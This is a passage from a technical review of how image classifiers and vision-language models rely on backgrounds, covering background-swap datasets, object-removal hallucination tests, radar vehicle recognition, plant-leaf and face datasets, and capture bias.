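The network in the last row has no CLS token and averages its patches instead, so the problem isn't specific to that token. A gain of one or two points is probably a fairer estimate. Even that gain may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the rule favours compact objects over spread-out scenery, and every composite is a compact object pasted onto a scene. The same preference could reduce accuracy on a photograph of a patio, where the labelled object fills much of the frame. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic and do not recommend it for practical use.

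### ImageNet-BG and its quality ratings

Piekarek and Szyc's ImageNet-BG needs no inpainting because its backgrounds come from other collections. Its 434,121 images include the unaltered pictures, and its backgrounds are either real (scenes and textures) or abstract (plain colours and noise).

Some objects make poor cut-outs, so the dataset includes human ratings of each class. An annotator scored each class for detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness and gave it an overall mark on a five-step scale from "bad" to "very good". Because the marks apply to whole classes, a class with a good mark can still contain bad cut-outs. The table shows accuracy on unaltered pictures and the points lost when the background changes, for a selection of the networks tested.

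| Network | Unaltered, all classes | Loss on abstract, all classes | Loss on real, all classes | Loss on real, "very good" classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.1% | 20.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| MobileNet V3 | 75.8% | 14.9 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 11.4 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

Real backgrounds do more harm than abstract ones, as one would expect if they supply evidence for other classes. But in each case, the loss on abstract backgrounds is more than half the loss on real ones. Pasting itself also contributes to the losses.

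Restricting the test to the best-rated classes roughly halves ConvNeXt-L's accuracy loss. The 6.4-point loss that Piekarek and Szyc report for this network in their summary matches the average for classes rated "good" or "very good". Which figure is right depends on the question, because the restriction removes more than the classes with damaged cut-outs. It also removes classes whose objects are hard to identify alone, for which a classifier is most likely to need the background. Averaged over the networks, accuracy for neck braces without a neck fell from 73.7% to 0.4% on real backgrounds, and for maypoles it fell from 98.4% to 10.2%. Seat belts and volleyballs, two of the Hard ImageNet classes, also lost more than 70 points.

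Some classes became easier to classify. Accuracy on loudspeakers rose from 62.2% to 80.1% on real backgrounds, likely because the original photographs often contain other objects with ImageNet labels, and replacing the background removes them. An average over all classes hides such gains, so it understates how much backgrounds affect predictions.

*Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu, 2025) describes a different dataset with an almost identical name, ImageNet-Bg, which contains 48,285 ImageNet images with the labelled content removed. The dataset tests whether backgrounds mislead models that should flag images containing none of the known classes.

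### Generated backgrounds for CLIP

Pasted objects keep their original lighting, so they often look out of place. A generative editor can instead redraw the scene around the object. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) did this in *Concept Regions Matter* with 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes. They told an image-editing model, Emu2, to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room or a railway track, and to leave the object intact. The resulting 33,000 pictures are part of a larger benchmark called COVAR. A version of CLIP, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, was 23.8 percentage points less accurate on them than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels.

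To find out how many errors the background had caused, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of each picture, blocked the network from using each group in turn, and recorded how far the match with the predicted label fell. This gave a heat map of the regions that the prediction relied on. They counted an error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the object. They classed an object-driven error as a fine-grained confusion if a language model judged that the wrong label looked similar to the right one.

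Only 15.6% of CLIP's errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven, and 9.1% of its errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures were. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that confusion between similar classes is the main source of error and that a fall in accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance. Their own results make this hard to accept in full. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the new pictures, so background-driven errors occurred on about 7.5% of them. Accuracy fell by three times that much, although only the background was supposed to have changed.

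Two explanations seem plausible. Emu2 may have altered the objects despite being told to leave them intact, or the background may affect the answer even when the heat map lies on the object. In one example, CLIP took a barn spider on a beach for a crab, and the heat map fell on the beach. But a beach could also change which of two similar animals a classifier chooses while most of the evidence still comes from the animal, and the method would count that as a fine-grained confusion. Pasting the original pixels avoids the first problem but leaves visible seams. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, 2024) also changes backgrounds with text-to-image models, and adds a search for backgrounds that mislead the classifier, which makes it especially important to check that the object itself has not changed.

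The benchmark is more convincing on object size. Agarwal and colleagues made objects relatively smaller by extending the pictures outwards onto canvases up to eight times larger, with a mask protecting the original object. They also generated new viewpoints of each picture. Both changes roughly halved CLIP's accuracy, from 52.2% to 25.0% for smaller objects and to 26.1% for new viewpoints. But the share of errors driven by the background rose to 33.9% with smaller objects and only to 16.8% with new viewpoints. Smaller objects also raised this share in each of the other 17 models they tested, including the largest.

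This agrees with *Corner Cases*, where replacing an object's background with a random one reduced accuracy far more when the object was small. ImageNet-OOC1k doesn't vary size deliberately, and its objects are fairly large, with boxes that cover about a fifth of the picture on average. For small objects, accuracy would probably fall with distance by more than the 9 to 19 points that Bersch and colleagues measured.

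## Vision-language models asked about an object that has been removed

The classifiers in the earlier tests have to output a label from a list, even when the object is gone. A vision-language model takes a picture and a text question and generates a text answer, which can be that the object is absent. Its two main parts are a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, which turns the picture into tokens, and a large language model, which processes those tokens together with the question to produce the answer.

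An experimenter can remove the skis from a photograph and ask a model, "Is there a ski in the image?" The hallucination rate is the share of pictures without the object for which the model answers yes, and it is the counterpart of background-only accuracy. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced an early test of this kind, POPE, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. POPE asks a model about individual objects. They found that models were especially likely to report absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

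The hallucination rate has no fixed chance level. A model that ignores the background can have a rate of 100% by always answering "yes" or 0% by always answering "no". The rate therefore measures background reliance only when compared with a baseline, such as the same model's rate on pictures with other surroundings. Accuracy on pictures that contain the object also matters, because a model can lower its hallucination rate just by answering "no" more often.

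### Pictures with and without a cue

*SpurLens* automates the comparison between surroundings. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that commonly appear in pictures of the target object. Further questions to GPT-4 weed out candidates that are part of the object, that nearly always appear with it, or that a detector would struggle to find.
2. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object, scores every picture for every candidate.
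3. For each candidate, the researchers take the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. They ask the model about the target object in three differently worded yes/no questions.
4. They keep the candidate for which the share of yes answers differs most between the two groups.

If none of the pictures contains the target object, the difference is the gap in hallucination rate:

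HR gap = HR_s − HR_c

Here HR_s is the rate on pictures with the cue and HR_c is the rate on pictures without it. If every picture contains the object, the same subtraction gives the difference in recognition rates. Meta's Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

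The researchers first used ordinary photographs that never contained the object, so they needed no masks. Averaged over 100 ImageNet classes, the hallucination rates of five models were 5% to 19% with the cue and 0.2% to 1.9% without it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the newest of the five, had the highest rate with the cue (18.8%).

Selecting the largest of many gaps overstates its size. To see by how much, the researchers ranked the pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest recognition gap. On Hard ImageNet, the largest random gap for Llama 3.2 was 8.5 points, compared with 15.0 for the chosen cue. For Qwen2-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, it was 5.3 points, compared with 5.9, so the chosen cue's gap could be almost entirely noise.

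### Dropping the object's tokens

To remove the object from a picture, the researchers used the outlines supplied with Hard ImageNet and MSCOCO and dropped the object's tokens, as in the experiments on missingness bias. Qwen2-VL merges its 14-pixel patches in 2 × 2 blocks, so they dropped whole squares of 28 × 28 pixels.

As a check, Qwen2-VL was asked whether anything was wrong with a picture of a howler monkey. When the monkey was painted black, its outline was still visible, and the model described the silhouette of an animal floating in the air. When the tokens covering the monkey were dropped instead, only a gap in the position codes remained, and the model described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong.

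The table gives average hallucination rates on Hard ImageNet pictures after the removal. LLaVA 1.6 is another open model.

| Model | Tokens dropped, with cue | Tokens dropped, without cue | Black fill, with cue | Black fill, without cue | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2% | 37.2% | 53.1% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 31.5% | 20.4% | 44.0% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 45.7% | 34.6% | 40.5% | 31.3% | 0.0% |

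The rates are far higher than on ordinary photographs, even without the cue. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar look of the altered pictures, but completely black pictures are also unfamiliar and produced rates of at most 6.6%. A more likely reason is that the altered pictures still show most of what usually appears with the removed object. For example, a skiing picture without goggles can still show snow, poles and boots.

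The fill also matters here. A black fill raised Llama's rate with the cue by 12.5 points and lowered LLaVA's by 5.2, which reversed the two models' order.

Some classes have much larger gaps than the average. For skis, the gap was 56.7 points for Qwen2-VL and 62.7 for Llama 3.2, both with goggles as the cue, and 66.0 for LLaVA 1.6 with a slope as the cue. Each class's largest gap, averaged over the 15 classes, is 27 to 33 points depending on the model, while the gaps in the table are 11 to 13. The researchers chose the cues for each class to maximise this gap, so the table probably uses cues chosen another way.

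A model with a small gap may still rely on the background. For howler monkeys, the gaps for cues such as fallen logs and bananas were only 2.7 to 9.3 points. Nearly every photograph of a howler monkey shows foliage, so there are few pictures without it to compare. The method discards candidates that almost always accompany the object, so it can find only cues that are sometimes missing.

The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations by changing the question. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture before answering cut its hallucination rate on photographs showing only a cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition of real objects without their cues fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. Warning it about the strongest cue cut the hallucination rate to 4.8% and reduced recognition by only 3 points. The same warning lowered Llama 3.2's rate only from 11.0% to 10.3%. Part of the problem arises before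 the image reaches the language model. Simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's vision encoder had an average recognition gap of 8.2 points on Hard ImageNet, slightly more than the full model's.

### The same question before and after an edit

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024), short for "before-after", compares 500 MSCOCO photographs with 1,727 edited copies, each with one kind of object removed. A program outlined the object, widened the outline slightly and inpainted the area. People then discarded or repaired poor results, since a leftover shadow or a cat's tail can reveal what had been removed.

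For a question about the removed object, the correct answer changes from yes to no. Four measures cover the possible outcomes:

- **True understanding** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly both times.
- **Ignorance** is the share that it gets wrong both times.
- **Stubbornness** is the share for which it gives the same answer both times, either yes (positive) or no (negative).
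- **Indecision** concerns objects that the edit did not touch. It is the share of those questions for which the answer changes between right and wrong.

The first three add up to 100%. The hallucination rate after removal is positive stubbornness plus ignorance, the two cases in which the model answers yes to the edited picture. The number after each model's name is the size of its language model in billions of parameters.

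| Model | Yes before removal | Yes after removal | True understanding | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 6.4% |
| InstructBLIP, 13 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructBLIP, 7 | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 5.2% |
| Shikra, 7 | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 5.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2, 7 | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 7.0% |

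Accuracy over all the questions hides this failure, because most of them concern objects that were never in the picture or are still there. The larger LLaVA answered 74.9% of them correctly. Shikra did best, and Moon and colleagues suggest that its training on object locations helped. It was also the least likely to answer yes before the edit, so some of its advantage may come from a general tendency to answer no.

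A general tendency to answer yes does not explain these rates. The precision and recall that Moon and colleagues report imply that the larger LLaVA wrongly answered yes to about 34% of all questions whose correct answer was no, but to 72% of those about removed objects. For Shikra, the figures are 12% and 32%. Something about the pictures, most obviously the scene that used to contain the removed objects, made the models especially likely to report them.

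Traces of the object left after removal could also contribute. Moon and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the area inside the object's box matched the object's name, and the score fell only from 53.7 to 47.9 after removal. They don't give a score for areas that never held the object, so the small drop could be due to remaining traces or to CLIP's response to the surroundings. Models' memory of their training pictures could also play a role. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) masked objects in pictures from the models' training data and found that models hallucinated more on pictures they had trained on.

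The inpainting model could also bias the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and vision-language models describe scenes with and without an object, tested this by regenerating all 1,306 edited scenes with a very different inpainting model. The gap between people and vision-language models remained.

### Removal tests on models from 2025 and 2026

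The models in *BEAF* are old, but newer ones still fail such tests. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,595 photographs in which one of two objects that usually occur together has been erased, such as the wheels under a skateboard. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters had the best score, 64.5%. The newer Qwen3.5, with 27 billion, scored 48.0%.

Averaged over the models, accuracy was 57.8% for direct questions and 69.3% for questions that first mentioned what one would normally expect, such as that skateboards typically have four wheels. It fell to 31.6% for questions that offered an absurd alternative, such as whether there were wheels or chicken wings under the skateboard. These questions assume that one of the two is present, so they also test whether a model will reject a false choice. Hallucination rates therefore depend on the wording of the question, much as background-only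 accuracy depends on how the foreground region is filled.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors by the reasoning the tested models wrote out. It attributed 34.8% of the errors to the scene, 33.2% to a visible activity, and 26.9% to a visible part or counterpart of the missing object. These shares are rough because a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer.

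In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They removed an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 pictures and asked the models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the unedited pictures, the models correctly reported the part 93% to 98% of the time. The table shows how five of the models answered for the edited pictures.

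| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest hallucination rate of the ten models if "hard to see" counts as a hallucination, and the lowest if only "clearly visible" counts. The test also uses only 118 pictures, which gives a margin of error of up to nine points either way, so it is better at showing that the failure exists than at ranking models.

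Longer reasoning did not help GPT-5.2, which was right 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% with the most, a difference that could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated detector result reporting that the part was absent. The largest gain was 24.5 points, for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and most models still scored below 75%. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of deeply embedded expectations. But discounting a detector's result can be reasonable, since the real detector OWLv2 found the part in only 47.4% of the unedited pictures at its default setting.

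### Recognising an object without its scene

The reverse experiment keeps the object and removes the scene. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) showed two models 2,392 objects from eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Each object appeared once in its full scene and once with everything else painted grey. The models chose the object's name from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

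| Model | Full scene | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5 | 91% | 76% |

Of every 100 objects, LLaVA recognised 71 on grey and 62 in the scene, while InternVL recognised 76 on grey and 91 in the scene. These differences are net changes, since a scene can help with some objects and mislead on others. InternVL gained at least 15 of the 24 objects it had missed on grey, and LLaVA lost at least 9 of the 71 it had recognised. If the scene helped LLaVA recognise 10 objects it had missed on grey, it must also have made LLaVA miss 19 that it had recognised.

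The choice of options probably contributes to both results. The seven wrong options are typical objects from the other seven kinds of scene, so a model that recognises a kitchen can rule out most of them without finding the object. This raises accuracy in the full scene. However, the question asks which object is present without pointing to one, so a model may be marked wrong for picking an option that is visible elsewhere in the room. The grey fill removes both effects. Both models named the full scene correctly more than 96% of the time, so they must have used the same information differently.

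Vilas and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each model connects objects with scenes. When they asked separately about the object and the scene in the grey pictures, InternVL's two answers were compatible 84% of the time and LLaVA's 62%. A fitting scene should help a model that combines the two kinds of evidence well, but may hinder one that treats them separately.

Their measurements inside the networks complicate this account. They compared each model's internal representation of the object's patches with and without the scene. The average similarity was 0.68 for InternVL and 0.57 for LLaVA, where 1 means no change in direction. InternVL's representation of the object changed less, although its accuracy changed more. Perhaps the scene helps InternVL mainly through the background tokens, which the language model can also use to choose an answer.

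The grey fill may account for some of InternVL's 15-point loss, but not for LLaVA's improvement. The models also differ in picture resolution, language model and training data, and comparing two models can't separate these causes. The grey picture still leaves some context, since LLaVA chose the right one of the eight scenes from the object alone 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%.

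## Radar vehicles, plant leaves and other sets that share a recording background

In most ImageNet photographs, the background helps identify the object because the two belong together, as snow and skis do. But a background can also match the label by accident. Suppose a team photographs all the objects of one class on Monday and all those of the next class on Tuesday. The light, the camera settings and the surface under the objects will differ slightly between the two days, and a classifier can learn those differences instead of the differences between the objects. This is called capture bias, and the traces that a session leaves in its pictures are called capture artefacts. Unlike snow behind skis, these artefacts don't help classify pictures from other sessions.

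### Vehicles in radar pictures

Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from the echoes received by a moving radar. Grass and soil appear as a speckled texture called clutter. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where it blocks the radar beam.

MSTAR, a public set covering ten military vehicles, has been the standard test of vehicle recognition in radar images for more than 25 years. Networks train on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then identify the vehicles in images taken at 15°, now with about 99% accuracy.

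Researchers have doubted this score since 2004, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews their evidence. Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using clutter that was identical in the training and test pictures. Zhou, Wang, Bai and Hui (2018) trained a network on clutter alone, and it scored over 40%, where chance is 10%. Belloni and colleagues (2021) tested a trained classifier with an accuracy of 98%. Its accuracy fell to 33% when they removed the clutter from the test pictures and to 27% when they masked the vehicle. Missingness bias may explain part of both drops. Swapping the clutter is a cleaner test, and Geng and colleagues (2023) found that it lowered accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

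Shaya repeated the background-only experiment with a modern network and extended it to a newer dataset. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced this dataset, which covers 40 civilian vehicle types recorded in several scenes, as a replacement for MSTAR. Images in both datasets are 128 × 128 pixels. Shaya set either a square centred on the vehicle or everything outside it to zero, then trained a separate ImageNet-pretrained ConvNeXt-Small on each kind of image. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the width of the square in brackets.

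| Dataset | Full picture | Square removed | Only the square kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% (96 pixels) | 98.5% (64 pixels) | 10.0% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% (80 pixels) | 87.3% (80 pixels) | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, removing the larger square leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network scored 74.9% with a 64-pixel square removed, hardly more than with the larger one, so the signal isn't concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch scored 39.9% on a frame eight pixels wide.

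The frame may include part of the vehicle's shadow. At 15°, a shadow is 3.7 times as long as the vehicle is high, so its tip could extend past the square. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) reached 77.0% on MSTAR with the shadow alone. But the wider square hides more of the shadow and lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.6 points, so shadows are probably not the main source of the signal. The details of the MSTAR recordings that might explain the link between ground and vehicle are not public.

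The way ATRNet-STAR is split probably explains much of the 63.3%. The official standard split randomly assigns 70% of the pictures to training and 30% to testing. Shaya warns that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and so avoided making new random splits, but the official split has the same weakness. Many test pictures must therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set that shows the same patch of ground, and a network can match the ground without learning anything about which vehicles drive on which terrain.

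### Ruling out the mask

Shaya guarded against mask leakage by making the square the same size in every picture of a set, which hides the vehicle's size. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so Shaya also trained a network on the mask alone, a map of hidden and visible pixels. It scored 5.2%, about twice chance but far below 63.3%. MSTAR doesn't need this control because its vehicles are all centred, so the mask never changes.

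As a third precaution, Shaya stretched the contrast of each picture using only the pixels left visible. If the calculation had included the vehicle, a very bright one would have darkened the surrounding ground, leaving a trace of the vehicle after its removal.

### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has an official split by scene, with sandstone and bare soil for training and a factory area, an urban area and woodland for testing. The next table compares accuracy on the test scenes with accuracy on held-out pictures from the training scenes.

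| Network's input | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the square kept | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Square removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

In new scenes, the background-only network's accuracy falls from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above that of the network that gets only the mask's position. What it learned about the ground is almost useless there. For a network that gets the full picture, removing the ground raises accuracy by 8 points, and the gain appears in all three new scenes.

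*ATRNet-STAR* suggests that networks do so badly on new scenes because of background interference, and Shaya presents the 8 points as a direct measurement of it. But when the scene changes, the full-picture network loses 74 points and the network that sees only the square still loses 64. Most of the loss must have another cause, unless the ground inside the square is responsible. That is possible, because the typical vehicle's bounding box is 45 pixels wide and fills less than a third of an 80-pixel square. A tighter mask would help settle whether the ground inside the square is the cause.

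In another experiment, Shaya deliberately tied a recording condition to the classes. Networks trained on pictures of 40 vehicle types taken at 15° and 60°, but ten of the types had pictures at 15° only. When tested at 60°, the networks recognised these ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures at 60°. They assigned 89.5% of the 60° pictures of these ten types to one of the other 30, whereas random guessing would assign 75%. The networks apparently learned that a picture that looks like a 60° recording must show one of those 30. Every type took a turn in the 15°-only group, and the number of training pictures per type stayed the same, so neither the choice of types nor the number of pictures explains the result.

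### A network pretrained on radar pictures

In Shaya's tests, pretraining on radar pictures instead of photographs did not appear to make a network pay more attention to the vehicle. SARATR-X, which had learned from about 180,000 radar pictures by filling in hidden parts of them, was as accurate on full pictures as ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% against ConvNeXt's 73.3% on MSTAR, and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR.

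Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but these scores don't support that. Each network was trained on pictures without vehicles, so its score measures how well it can classify from the background alone, not how much it relies on the background when a vehicle is present. The scene change is better evidence. In that test, removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8.0. The 1.3-point gap is too small to establish that one relies on the background more than the other. The results do show that pretraining on radar pictures doesn't stop a network from relying on the background.

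### Eight pixels from a picture of a leaf

PlantVillage is the most studied collection for detecting plant diseases. It has 54,305 pictures of single leaves in 38 classes, each pairing a crop with a disease or the label "healthy". The photographers picked the leaves, placed them against a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with one camera. Networks usually score above 98% on it, but Mohanty and colleagues (2016) found their network's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% on pictures from other online sources.

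Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each picture to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, trained on those pixels and predicted the correct class for 49.0% of the test pictures. Noyan puts chance at 2.6%. The same procedure scored 11.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, where chance is 10%.

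A plain sheet behind a leaf has no natural connection with potato blight, so Noyan attributes the 49.0% accuracy mainly to capture bias. That seems right, although some of the pixels may show part of a long leaf that reaches the edge of the frame. The random split may also have divided photographs taken moments apart between the training and test sets.

Mohanty and colleagues had removed the backgrounds and lost less than one point of accuracy, which might suggest that networks don't need this signal. Noyan answers that light and focus affect the leaf as well as the sheet. To show this, Noyan trained classifiers on a single number per picture, its blurriness. They scored 11.7% using whole pictures, 10.0% using the leaf alone and 10.8% using the background alone. The argument is sound, but these figures add little to it because the classes differ greatly in size, and always naming the largest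 one might score nearly as well.

Unequal classes also matter in Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei's (2026) *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, which used 20,638 PlantVillage pictures in 15 classes. They trained their network on equal shares of original pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds to discourage it from using backgrounds. It scored 98.97% on original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with a chance level of 6.7%, but always naming the largest class would score about 15.5%. The network did more than name the largest class, because its average score per class was also well above what a constant answer could achieve.

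Some of the remaining signal probably comes from the leaves. Molhi and colleagues attribute it to the leaf outlines that their masks left behind. Their program found the leaf by colour, and they acknowledge it can fail on discoloured leaves. Any brown, diseased tissue it missed would stay in the "background-only" picture as direct evidence of the disease. Molhi and colleagues give a background-only score just for the retrained network, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped.

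### Faces and objects identified from a corner

Background-only tests are older than the neural networks that now dominate image classification. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, cut a rectangle containing no face or hair from every picture in seven sets of portraits. A program described each rectangle with 2,633 numbers, mostly about texture, edges and brightness, and matched it to the most similar training examples. The accuracies are averages over 50 random training/test splits.

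| Face set | People | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B | 10 | 99% | 10% |
| Essex | 100 | 97% | 1% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| ORL | 40 | 78.8% | 2.5% |
| Indian, women | 22 | 73% | 4.5% |
| Indian, men | 39 | 58% | 2.6% |
| Colour FERET | 994 | 13.5% | 0.1% |

These results don't all have the same cause. Most of the ORL rectangles contain some clothing, and the makers of the Essex set deliberately gave each person a different background. JAFFE is a much clearer case of capture bias, because its rectangles look blank. In Yale B, the same scene is visible behind everyone, yet the program could tell the ten people apart almost perfectly. Dhar and Shamir (2021) later trained a convolutional network on small corner patches from Yale Faces B, and it reached 87.8% accuracy against a chance level of 3.57%, according to Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) in *Identifying Bias in Deep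 Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*.

Shamir proposed correcting a published accuracy for this effect. If C is the accuracy on the faces, B the accuracy on the blank areas and N the number of people, the corrected accuracy is

P = C − (B − 1/N)

The formula gives too low an accuracy. For MSTAR with a 64-pixel square, the result is 98.5 − (74.9 − 10) = 33.6%. In effect, the formula counts every picture that can be identified from the background as one in which the network could not have recognised the vehicle. Many pictures can be identified either way, so P is closer to a worst case than to the "actual" accuracy.

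Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, moved on from faces to objects. They identified 81.1% of the pictures in COIL-20, a set of 20 objects on a turntable, from patches of 20 × 20 pixels, but this did not test the background because the patches came from the centre, where the object is. For NEC Animals, which has 60 objects in front of a standard background, they also used patches from the bottom right corner. These patches look alike and contain no part of the object, yet the program got 33.7% right, where chance is 1.7%. Larger corners, 200 pixels wide, gave 45.5%.

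Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on corner patches of 20 × 20 pixels. The network scored 17% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes where chance is 10%, and 27.8% on COIL-20, where chance is 5%. Erukude takes the contrast as evidence that pictures made under controlled conditions contain more artefacts. COIL-20 is a doubtful example because its makers had removed the background, so a corner patch is either plain black or shows part of the object.

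### An industrial set with no background signal

Recording classes one at a time does not always leave a trace that a classifier can use. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) present 3.1 million pictures of small objects, such as nuts and seeds, falling past a camera in a sorting machine. They recorded one class at a time, which can cause capture bias, but they checked the lighting and camera against a reference target.

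To look for artefacts, Krumpl and colleagues painted over the objects in seven almond-related classes with the blue of the machine's backdrop. A ResNet-18 trained on the original pictures scored 95.60% on them and 13.97% with the objects painted over, close to the 14.3% expected by chance for seven equal classes. Another ResNet-18, trained on the painted pictures, scored 18.81%. It also scored exactly 18.81% on the original pictures and on pictures with only the background replaced, so it was almost certainly giving the same answer every time, with 18.81% being that class's share of the test set. They report similar results for other classes, including wheat.

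The blue paint nearly matches the backdrop, so this test should suffer less from mask leakage than one with a black fill. But it can't detect artefacts that affect only the objects. A blue lamp lights the backdrop and separate white lamps light the objects from the front, so a change in the white lamps between two classes would alter how the objects look but not the backdrop. Only the reference target protects against that.

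### Telling an artefact from context

A background signal must be an artefact if nothing in the background could be related to the object, as with the sheets in PlantVillage and the corners in NEC Animals. For photographs of real places, researchers need another test, and the most useful is to train on one collection and test on another. Water around boats should still help a classifier on the second collection, but a quirk of one recording session, such as slightly dim lighting, should not.

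Model and Shamir trained and tested classifiers to tell cars from animals using image patches from four datasets. Accuracy was between 62.7% and 72.6% when the training and test patches came from the same dataset, but fell to about chance, between 48.4% and 52.1%, when they came from different datasets. The patches were taken from the centre of the pictures and included parts of the cars and animals, but these parts did not help to classify patches from another dataset.

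A background signal that still predicts the class in independently recorded pictures can't be an artefact of the first recording, but one that disappears could be either an artefact or real context, which also varies from place to place. Camels, for example, stand on sand in one country and on grass in a zoo in another. The collapse of the background-only network on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes therefore shows that its signal was local, but not whether it came from the ground itself or the recording process.

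Erukude and colleagues propose a test that needs no second dataset. They apply a wavelet transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine detail, and retrain the network on the transformed pictures. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette, stayed at 100% on COIL-20 and rose from 70% to 80% on Yale Faces. They conclude that the transform reduces the use of context and preserves or strengthens artefacts. The evidence is thin because accuracy on COIL-20 could not rise above 100%, the Yale test set has only 90 pictures, and any loss of detail may lower accuracy more on varied photographs.

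If each class was recorded in only one session, no split of the pictures can separate the session from the class, and only new pictures will help. Cropping to the object does not help either, because the lamp that lit the background also lit the object. To prevent the problem, Model and Shamir recommend photographing the classes in random order or recording the training and test pictures in completely separate sessions.

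## Medical images with the diseased part removed

Medical images can carry traces of how they were made, just as radar and leaf pictures do. Hospitals use different scanners, and doctors draw on the skin around a mole or lay a ruler beside it. If such traces are more common in pictures of sick patients, a network can use them to reach the right diagnosis and then fail at another hospital. To test for this, researchers delete the part of the image that a doctor would examine, such as the mole or the lungs, and check whether a network can still tell sick patients from healthy ones.

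### The AUC

Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

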